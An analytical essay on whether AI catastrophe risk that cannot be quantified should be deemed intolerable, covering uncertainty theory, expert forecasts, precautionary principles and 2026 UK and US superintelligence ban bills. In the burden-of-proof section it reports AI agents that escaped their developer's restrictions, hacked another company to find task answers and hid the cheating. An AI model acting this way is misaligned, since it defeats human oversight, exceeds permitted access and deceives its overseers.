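# Whether an AI Catastrophe Risk That Cannot Be Quantified Should Count as Intolerable

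## The claim and the terms it uses

Regulators deciding whether to allow a dangerous activity usually ask how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. They can often answer both questions for a chemical works or a railway, because engineers have records of past failures. The likelihood is harder to estimate for advanced artificial intelligence, because the harms people fear from it extend to human extinction and there is no record of similar events. Some people respond with a rule, called the disqualification rule here, that an activity is intolerable whenever nobody can credibly bound its chance of causing a catastrophe.

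A credible bound on a probability is a figure that the evidence justifies treating as the highest that probability could be. Every probability is at most 1, so the bound has to be low enough to matter, and someone has to decide how low that is.

The disqualification rule applies when nobody can quantify an activity's risk, and it applies just as firmly if the activity is in fact almost harmless. People sometimes mistake the rule for a claim that the risk is high, which would need different evidence. For example, if an engineer can show that a dam has a one in ten chance of bursting this winter, that number is the reason for emptying the reservoir. Someone can therefore defend the rule without believing that AI will probably cause a disaster. A critic who thinks a disaster unlikely still has to say what evidence supports that opinion.

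The disqualification rule also goes further than the view that uncertainty is a reason for care, which nearly everyone accepts. Under the rule, no benefit can outweigh the uncertainty. By contrast, a health ministry that is unsure about a new drug may order more trials and restrict the first prescriptions, but still approve the drug because patients stand to gain a great deal.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

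In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight split the everyday idea of risk in two to explain why businesses make profits. He kept the word "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, generally "because the situation dealt with is in a high degree unique".

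Running the same test on AI many times gives an example of risk in Knight's sense. Andrew Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, mentions an analysis in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. That figure is a reasonable estimate for the next run of the same simulation but not for a real crisis, because nobody knows how far human leaders would defer to the AI or how much the simulation's world of two blocs around 1960 resembles the present one.

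John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, described knowledge of the future as "fluctuating, vague and uncertain". His examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the date at which a new invention would become obsolete. Roulette was not uncertain in this sense, and the weather was only moderately so. Keynes saw that people still have to act, and that they use substitutes for the probability they lack, such as assuming that the future will resemble the past. He thought such techniques "liable to collapse". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the AI version of this assumption, which is that AI will not produce horrific harm because earlier inventions did not.

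Sunstein's definitions are the most useful for regulation. He defines Knightian uncertainty as a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. His AI example is the chance that the technology will cause horrific harm within the next fifty years. He asks whether the right number is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for choosing among them.

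Under bounded uncertainty, people know that a probability lies within a range but have no reason to favour any figure in it. For example, testers might show that an AI agent deletes files it should have kept on between 1% and 5% of tasks. Knowing that range might be enough to decide whether to use the agent. Sunstein treats known risk and Knightian uncertainty as ends of a continuum. A probability between 1.99% and 2% is practically a known risk, while one between 1% and 99% is close to pure Knightian uncertainty.

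Ignorance is worse than either, because people cannot specify even the kind of harm they face. An AI example is hard to give, since naming the harm would turn ignorance into uncertainty. The closest example is a kind of damage from future systems that nobody has yet identified as a threat.

The step from "unmeasurable" to "intolerable" needs an argument of its own. Knight himself remarked that, for someone facing a single instance, it makes "no difference for conduct" whether anyone can measure the chance. That person turns an opinion about the chance into a fraction and then treats it like any other chance. Knight attached several reservations to the remark, but it poses a difficulty for the disqualification rule, because a catastrophe that ends everything is a clear case of a single instance.

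### The die with three unseen faces

Risk analysts distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. A player has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The player's uncertainty about which face will land on top is aleatoric, while their uncertainty about the other three faces is epistemic, because what is on those faces is already fixed.

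One of the three visible faces has a star, so a player who assumes the hidden faces are like the visible ones will put the chance of a star at 1/3. Lohn uses the term Belief for the strength of the evidence that a star will come up, which is 1/6 because only one of the six faces certainly has a star. Lohn uses Plausibility for the extent to which a star could come up given the evidence, which is 4/6 because two faces are certainly blank and the other four may have stars.

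A Belief of 1/6 in a star does not make the player 5/6 confident of a blank. The evidence against a star covers two faces, and the three hidden faces count for neither side. Lohn writes the whole position as a triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], for the evidence in favour, the evidence against, and ignorance. The estimate of 1/3 comes from dividing the evidence in favour by the evidence on both sides:

(1/6) ÷ (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3

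The ignorance has dropped out of the sum, and nobody who heard only "one third" could tell how many faces the player had seen.

If the player turned over the hidden faces, the three answers would meet. They would all become 1/6 if those faces were blank and 4/6 if they all had stars. The roll would remain as random as before. In Sunstein's vocabulary the die is a case of bounded uncertainty, since the chance of a star cannot be below 1/6 or above 4/6. Cover all six faces and the range spreads to everything between 0 and 1. That is pure Knightian uncertainty, and it is the condition at which the disqualification rule takes aim. (Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility do not always work as lower and upper limits on a probability, because evidence from experts who contradict one another can break that reading. For a single die it holds.)

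Lohn argues that ignorance matters much more than randomness in AI catastrophe. He uses a 0.25 probability of extinction by 2100, the figure from a "concerned" group in a study of AI risk, to show that experts with very different levels of ignorance can give the same probability. One expert might have evidence of 0.25 in favour, 0.75 against, and no ignorance, while another has 0.001 in favour, 0.003 against, and 0.996 of ignorance. The Plausibility of extinction is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.997 for the second.

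A defender of the disqualification rule in effect asks for the Plausibility and refuses to proceed while it stays high. Lohn makes a weaker recommendation, that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side, though he expects that the answers may alarm people into more aggressive policy.

### What "intolerable" means

In risk regulation, a risk is intolerable when it is so high that the activity must stop whatever its benefits. British regulators developed the term for nuclear power. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the inquiry's inspector asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, to publish guidelines on how much risk people should have to live with. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) defines tolerating a risk as living with it for the sake of some benefit,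 confident that somebody is controlling it properly. Above a certain level, a risk "cannot be justified in any ordinary circumstances". Below that level, an operator may go ahead after making the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, and may consider cost in deciding what is practicable.

HSE's later guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), classes an accident at a single major industrial site that would kill fifty or more people as intolerable if assessors estimate its frequency at more than one in five thousand a year. HSE rules out activities in the top region of its risk scale "whatever the level of benefits", unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons for keeping the activity. Outright bans have been rare, but one covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen whose physical properties make exposure very difficult to control.

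Applying the fifty-death criterion requires an estimate of the risk, so an activity cannot fail it merely because no estimate exists. HSE accepts that society will refuse some hazards because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Yet its usual response to an unmeasurable hazard is milder than a ban. It first asks for good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, either from evidence or from a plausible account of the cause. Assessors then construct credible scenarios, up to the worst possible, and regulate as if one of them were true. For instance, they may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer and put it under very strict controls. The disqualification rule applies "intolerable", HSE's word for the top of its scale of risk, to activities that nobody can place on that scale.

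AI companies adopted the word "intolerable" in May 2024, when the UK government announced that sixteen of them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to give specific examples of situations that would qualify. If a risk crosses a threshold, the company is to try safeguards first, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" only if they cannot bring the risk back below the threshold.

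The signatories may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, or other relevant factors, provided that somebody can check whether a model has crossed it. In practice, capabilities have been the easier choice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework describes qualitatively how a system could help someone cause severe harm. Testers can look for such a capability without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, so a company could keep its promise while that probability remained unknown.

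One clause comes closer to the disqualification rule. It allows companies to continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". On a strict reading, a company that cannot make this assessment may not proceed, so the burden of proof is on the developer. The clause sets no standard for how confident the assessment must be.

In hazardous industries, an assessment of this kind is usually presented as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. HSE explains that operators of British nuclear plants must satisfy government assessors with a safety case before they take important steps in building and running a plant.

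### The argument in four premises

The most developed argument for the disqualification rule uses the conditions under which the political philosopher John Rawls thought it made sense to follow maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later applied those conditions to environmental policy, and Sunstein considers applying them to AI. The argument against building or releasing a system runs as follows.

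1. Nobody can credibly bound the probability that the system will cause a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be extreme and irreversible.
3. People can bear to give up what the system would have brought them.
4. Under those conditions, the worst case should decide.

If all four premises are true, nobody should build or release the system. The objections are to different premises, and a successful objection to one does not affect the others.

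Some economists reject outright the idea that a probability can be impossible to bound. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein thinks Friedman was wrong and that Knightian uncertainty is real but rare in its pure form, and he expects that regulators can usually find at least a range of probabilities. The claim about severity is less open to dispute for extinction than for the smaller disasters that people also call AI catastrophes, some of which a society might survive and repair.

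The claim that people can bear the loss is much more open to objection. Sunstein writes that removing the worst cases associated with AI would also remove extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Those who think that halting AI would itself be dangerous go further, arguing that people might also give up their protection against some other catastrophe.

A critic can grant the rule's defenders all of that and still deny that the worst case should decide. Sunstein imagines a society that faces ten, twenty or a thousand potential catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many lesser hazards of known probability, some as high as 90%. If it pays to eliminate even one of the potential catastrophes, it may have nothing left for harms that are almost certain to happen. A different objection is that the rule rewards people for exaggerating their doubts about the evidence, since they can stop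 a project by declaring its dangers unmeasurable.

The argument also does not fully support the rule. Under the rule, an activity is intolerable if it could cause a catastrophe and there is no bound on the risk. The activity must then stop whatever its benefits, so the rule does not consider what people would give up. But the argument works only if people could bear to lose those benefits. Anyone who relies on it has to show that this is true of AI or give another reason to disregard the benefits, and Rawls's conditions do not provide one.

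## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be stated?

That argument's first premise is that nobody can credibly bound the probability of a catastrophe. Yet many people have published figures for it. Nearly all of these concern AI in general over several decades, whereas a regulator applying the disqualification rule would have to judge a particular system. The figures also differ so much that it is hard to know whether to trust any of them.

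### How far the estimates diverge

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in particular threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% (the 0.0038 that Lohn cites), and the median AI expert put it at 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed its forecasts much after four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

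Lohn also cites estimates of 0.001 from a sceptical group and 0.25 from a concerned one. Both come from a 2023 follow-up study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The organisers wanted two groups that disagreed strongly, so they recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts worried about AI. The 250-fold gap is therefore partly a result of the selection and is a poor guide to how much experts in general differ.

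The study is better evidence on whether argument can close such a gap. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. (These figures are for existential catastrophe by 2100, which included extinction and also a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.)

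Surveys of larger groups have not produced agreement either. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on almost the same question from the audience at a public event at Harvard University. The audience had chosen to attend, so their answers mainly show how much the result depends on who is asked.

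Some of the disagreement may come from ignorance of the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. But ignorance cannot explain why the participants in the 2023 study, who had spent weeks on those ideas, still gave estimates that differed more than a hundredfold.

Estimates of the risk also depend on how fast AI is expected to progress. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). An earlier paper on the same panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert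 AI Panel* (2025), attributes only about half the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if a government knew which expert to trust.

The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of respondents. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, cites a survey in which the Institute asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. The Institute then gave respondents examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Experts may be less suggestible than the public, but at least one of the two medians must be wrong by orders of magnitude.

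Closer agreement would not by itself make the figures credible. Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks these answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published surveys of experts.

### Whether any method can produce a usable number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability estimate, and that none works for extinction from AI.

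One way to estimate a probability is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no group of similar cases for AI. Another way is deduction from a reliable model. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact larger than any on record because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guessing. They looked for quantitative models in the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave, and found speculation instead. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

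People often trust a guess from someone whose earlier guesses were good. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no track record can reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one event in a hundred. Under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, the error costs the second forecaster roughly 0.01 points on each of those events. The average gap over all events is therefore about

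0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Chance variation in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting a gap of 0.0001 takes on the order of 1 ÷ 0.0001², or 100 million, forecasts. The same scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side.

Later evidence partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Participants' accuracy on the 38 tournament questions resolved by 2025 had no significant correlation with their views on long-term risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International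 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts 8.6%. It reached that level in July 2025. However, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that superforecasters deserve more trust than domain experts.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) proposes treating extinction from AI as a chain of events, estimating the probability of each event, and multiplying the probabilities. He argues that each event has precedents. AI already outperforms people in narrow fields such as chess. Existing systems have behaved in ways their designers did not want, including one that deleted data it was supposed to sort quickly. Many less capable species have died out since humans came to dominate the planet.

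Multiplying the probabilities of the links gives a number but magnifies errors. If a forecaster can say only that each of three links has a probability between 10% and 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%, a range that includes both the sceptics' median and the concerned group's. The links may also depend on one another. As titotal recounts, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination in 2015 by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination, and titotal suspects that Silver overlooked how much success at one stage raises the odds at the next. The same mistake would make an AI catastrophe look less likely than it is.

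There is also no accepted test for choosing which historical precedents to use. The concerned participants in the 2023 study reasoned, as Tokson does, from the extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, while the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Tokson also relies on expert opinion, saying that most AI experts put the risk at 10% or higher. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share was between 37.8% and 51.4% in the survey of researchers, and only the top of that range is a majority.

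Forecasters also argue that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, only in vaguer words. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has made a forecast that nobody can check. Numbers also help two people find out which future event would change their minds. One of the best such events that Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI systems could replicate themselves and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Numbers may well improve the discussion even if none is reliable enough to serve as a limit.

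### Whether everyone already has a probability

Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, thought we may treat people as if they had a probability for everything. Savage held that probability is a degree of belief, which people reveal through their choices. Suppose a regulator would rather bet on a chemical disaster next year than on drawing a red ball from an urn where 5 of the 100 balls are red, but would prefer the urn if 10 were red. The regulator's probability for the disaster is then between 5% and 10%, even if they insist they have no idea how likely it is. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but choices between policies might reveal a probability in the same way.

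Sunstein accepts that choices reveal probabilities of this sort but denies that these probabilities remove the uncertainty. He notes that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. He quotes the social theorist Jon Elster, who observed that a political scientist could be induced to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would consider acting on it.

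Sunstein also rejects the Principle of Insufficient Reason, under which people who know nothing about the probabilities should treat them as equal. The result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. The chance of catastrophe is a half if the options are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but two-thirds if they are "extinction", "collapse" and "neither".

Friedman and Savage may be right that consistent choices imply probabilities, but that would not refute the first premise. This is because a regulator's willingness to bet is evidence only about the regulator, and a credible bound on the probability of a catastrophe has to rest on evidence about AI.

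A stronger objection to the premise is Sunstein's view that bounded uncertainty is much more common than pure uncertainty. If regulators could show that the risk of catastrophe was between 1% and 5%, they would have a credible upper bound. But Sunstein offers that range as an illustration and does not derive one for AI. The surveys do not supply one either, because the true probability may lie outside the range of expert opinion. The first premise therefore looks sound for AI in general, since none of the many estimates provides a low upper bound that the evidence supports.

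### What Belief and Plausibility add

The table starts with Lohn's triplets for the two experts described earlier, who both put the probability at 0.25. He uses the next pair of triplets to show that the sceptical and concerned groups might agree about the evidence for catastrophe. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against catastrophe.

| Evidence for, evidence against, ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
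|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] (sceptical) | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] (concerned) | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 |

An expert who gives the first triplet is telling a minister that the evidence is complete and the danger is like the chance of rolling a one on a four-sided die. More research would not change the figure, and the minister can treat it as a known, though enormous, risk. An expert who gives the second triplet has almost no evidence either way. The 0.25 is then a ratio between two very small amounts of evidence, and new findings could move it almost anywhere, so the minister has good reason to pay for research before relying on it.

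The last two rows show the disagreement between the groups. Both groups have the same Belief in catastrophe, and their probabilities differ 250-fold only because the sceptics have far more evidence against it. Even so, the sceptics' Plausibility is about a half, so a defender of the disqualification rule who wanted a low Plausibility would not be satisfied by a probability of one in a thousand with that much ignorance.

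These triplets are hypothetical, since nobody had asked either group for its Belief or Plausibility. Lohn warns that policymakers should be as sceptical of such answers as of probabilities. The results also depend heavily on how the analyst interprets the experts' statements. Suppose that two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the analyst counts the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, their combined Plausibility, the upper figure, is 1. If the analyst counts them as evidence against catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a standard method of combining such judgements, gives a Plausibility of 0.042.

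### What unreliable estimates imply for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, because they think a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. Tokson agrees that the risk is uncertain, but he applies maximin and concludes that governments should regulate. Under the disqualification rule, the same uncertainty is a reason for a ban, because the burden of proof is on the developer. Other supporters of a ban rely on numerical estimates of the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports its case for a global halt by citing estimates of 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

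The unreliability of the estimates does not favour any of these policies without a further principle about liberty, worst cases or the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI are likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts were so poor. The question is fair, because even a claim about whether a policy would raise or lower the risk needs some evidence.

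The claim that the probability cannot be stated may mean that no number is trustworthy, or only that no trustworthy number falls below the limit. Suppose a government will accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% is 1,200 times that limit, and the concerned group's 20% is 200,000 times it. A government that trusted either group would stop, without having to decide which was right. One of the sceptics argued similarly that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". This is an ordinary judgement that a risk is intolerable, and it does not need the disqualification rule. If the limit were 1%, the sceptics' estimate would pass and the concerned group's would fail, so the government would have to decide which group to trust.

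A government that agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor would trust neither group's forecasts. As far as it knew, the probability might be 20% or one in a billion, so it could not show whether the risk was above or below its limit. It would need the disqualification rule to justify stopping, and something like Narayanan and Kapoor's presumption in favour of liberty to justify carrying on.

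## The strong precautionary principle and proposals to ban superintelligence

A government that trusts none of the risk estimates still has to decide whether AI companies may continue their work. The precautionary principle is the best-known guide to such decisions, and its supporters point to cases where waiting for proof went badly. Regulators often disregarded the danger of asbestos while its link with lung disease remained unproven. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that by the time scientists had established such links, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

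Under the weak precautionary principle, lack of certainty about a harm is no reason to delay reasonable protective measures. The strong precautionary principle requires governments to prevent or restrict an activity if serious harm cannot be ruled out, until somebody shows that it is safe. The disqualification rule is similar to the strong principle, as are several recent proposals to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that would far surpass people at almost all intellectual work.

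### Where the weak and strong versions differ

The philosopher Neil Manson (2002), in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*, found that the many versions of the principle share a three-part structure. The damage condition specifies the kind of harm that counts, and the knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. The third part is a remedy, which decision-makers should apply if an activity meets both conditions. The table divides three of the best-known texts into these parts.

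| Text | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982), paragraph 11(b) | Adverse effects of an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature | People do not fully understand the effects | The activity should not proceed |
| Rio Declaration (1992), Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Full scientific certainty is lacking | States may not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
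| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Harm to human health or the environment | Science has not fully established some causes and effects | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |

The knowledge conditions are all easy to meet, because scientists are hardly ever fully certain about anything. The damage conditions vary more. Rio applies only to serious or irreversible damage, while Wingspread applies to harm of any size. The remedies vary the most.

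Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration only bars governments from using unsettled science as a reason to do nothing about a possible harm. A government that does nothing because every available measure costs too much has not violated it. The principle also does not determine whether the activity itself may continue. This is the weak precautionary principle, and few people reject it.

The World Charter is older and much stricter. The UN General Assembly adopted it as a non-binding resolution, with only the United States voting against. Under paragraph 11(b), the proponents of a risky activity must first examine it exhaustively and demonstrate that its expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. The activity should not go ahead if its potential effects are "not fully understood". Few official texts come closer to the disqualification rule. Unlike that rule, however, the paragraph covers only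 activities "likely to pose a significant risk", and an assessor needs some idea of the probability to judge whether an activity meets that condition.

The Wingspread Statement came from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. Although people often cite it as the model of strong precaution, the "precautionary measures" it calls for could be as mild as a warning label or a smaller trial. The participants also wanted decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives. The statement leads to a ban only if a government decides to prohibit any activity whose proponents have failed to prove it safe.

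In Manson's terms, the disqualification rule's damage condition is catastrophe, its knowledge condition is the lack of a credible bound on the probability of catastrophe, and its remedy is to stop. The rule is more lenient than the strong principle because it applies only to catastrophe, and a developer can satisfy it by showing that the chance of catastrophe is low enough, without proving that the system is safe. The objection that strong precaution forbids everything, including precautions, may still apply to the rule.

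### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because it then decides the outcome. If nobody can show whether an AI system is safe or dangerous, the developer may release it when the regulator has to prove danger, but not when the developer has to prove safety.

Regulators have traditionally had to prove danger before restricting most activities. People who want to reverse this burden argue that a company profits from its product while others bear much of the harm, so it seems unfair for those others to also pay for the research that would protect them. They also argue that the maker usually knows most about the product and is best placed to test it. Most countries already regulate medicines this way, requiring manufacturers to run trials and satisfy a regulator before selling a new drug.

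The argument from fairness is strongest for extinction, which would kill people who had never used AI or earned anything from it. But the benefits of AI would not all go to its makers. If a system could discover a cure for a disease, most of the gain would go to patients, and they might object if a regulator blocked the system because its maker could not prove that it would never cause a catastrophe.

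The practical argument applies less well to AI than to drugs. In July 2026 it emerged that over a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents had found their way on to the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents also hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. A developer can know more about its system than any outsider and still know too little to prove it safe. It also has an incentive to choose tests that the system will pass, so reversing the burden of proof only works if somebody independent checks the evidence. Reversing the burden also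 doesn't settle how strong the proof must be, which the checker needs to know.

### A prohibition that scientists and the public could lift

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The harms it lists range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction, so its damage condition covers much more than catastrophe.

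This is a strong precautionary rule, but the prohibition could end if people who want to build superintelligence convinced scientists and the public. The signatories did not specify how many scientists make a consensus, but AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ so widely that the field is far from one by any reasonable definition. Researchers would also have to agree before anyone had built superintelligence, using theory and tests on weaker systems.

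Neither condition quite matches the disqualification rule. Scientists might agree that a design was controllable without quantifying the remaining risk. The condition about public support rests on the idea that people should have a say in a change of this size. It does not depend on measurement, since voters could reject a superintelligence that every expert thought harmless.

### The American and British bills

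Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 3 September, but Sanders's office called it "forthcoming" that day. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill still had no number when the sponsors unveiled it, so 23 September is the better date.

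The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers two kinds of system. The first is able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The second matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This second definition contains no damage condition, so it would cover a capable system even if no one expected it to do harm. It also includes AI that only matches human reasoning, which most people call artificial general intelligence and distinguish from superintelligence.

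Under the ban, even a system with a perfect safety case would remain illegal until Congress changed the law. In this respect the ban is stricter than the disqualification rule, under which a credible bound on the risk would be enough.

The pause is a different kind of measure. Companies would stop developing advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. They would then submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release, so the burden of proof would be on them, much as it is on drug companies. Casar defended this by comparison with other businesses, telling reporters that relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". The pause would end once the department existed and had its rules in place, even if scientists had learned nothing more about the chance of catastrophe. It is a remedy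 for missing oversight more than for missing knowledge. (A bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) in March has a similar form: it would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards.)

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people. This could affect existing AI, given what OpenAI's agents did in July. The bill is unlikely to pass the present Congress because Republicans have a majority and President Trump has resisted calls for more AI oversight.

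The British bill is closer to a finished law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* (2026) reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than seventy MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it.

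ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage" to national security because it is able to neutralise, circumvent or subvert the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Because the definition says "can", a prosecutor would have to show what the system could do, but not how likely it was to do it. The AI companies' capability thresholds avoid the need for a probability estimate in much the same way.

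Intentionally developing superintelligence would be a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Showing that the work was meant "to produce benefits of any kind" would not be a defense, which makes the activity intolerable in HSE's sense of the word. Following a voluntary safety code would not be a defense either.

Recklessly pursuing work would also be a crime if there was a substantial risk that it could lead to a superintelligence. Courts would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved an AI system's "precursor skills", such as carrying out cyberattacks or manipulating people without meaningful human direction. This would partly reverse the burden of proof. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable person would have acted differently, but the developer would have to argue that the improvement was not dangerous. Tests by the UK's AI Security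 Institute found that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the makers of almost any new leading model might face the presumption.

Automating AI research would be a separate offence if the AI worked with enough autonomy, and the maximum sentence would again be life. This part of the bill could affect current practice. The Institute wrote that companies "are now using AI to build their next models" in a letter that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee on 30 November (transcribed in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

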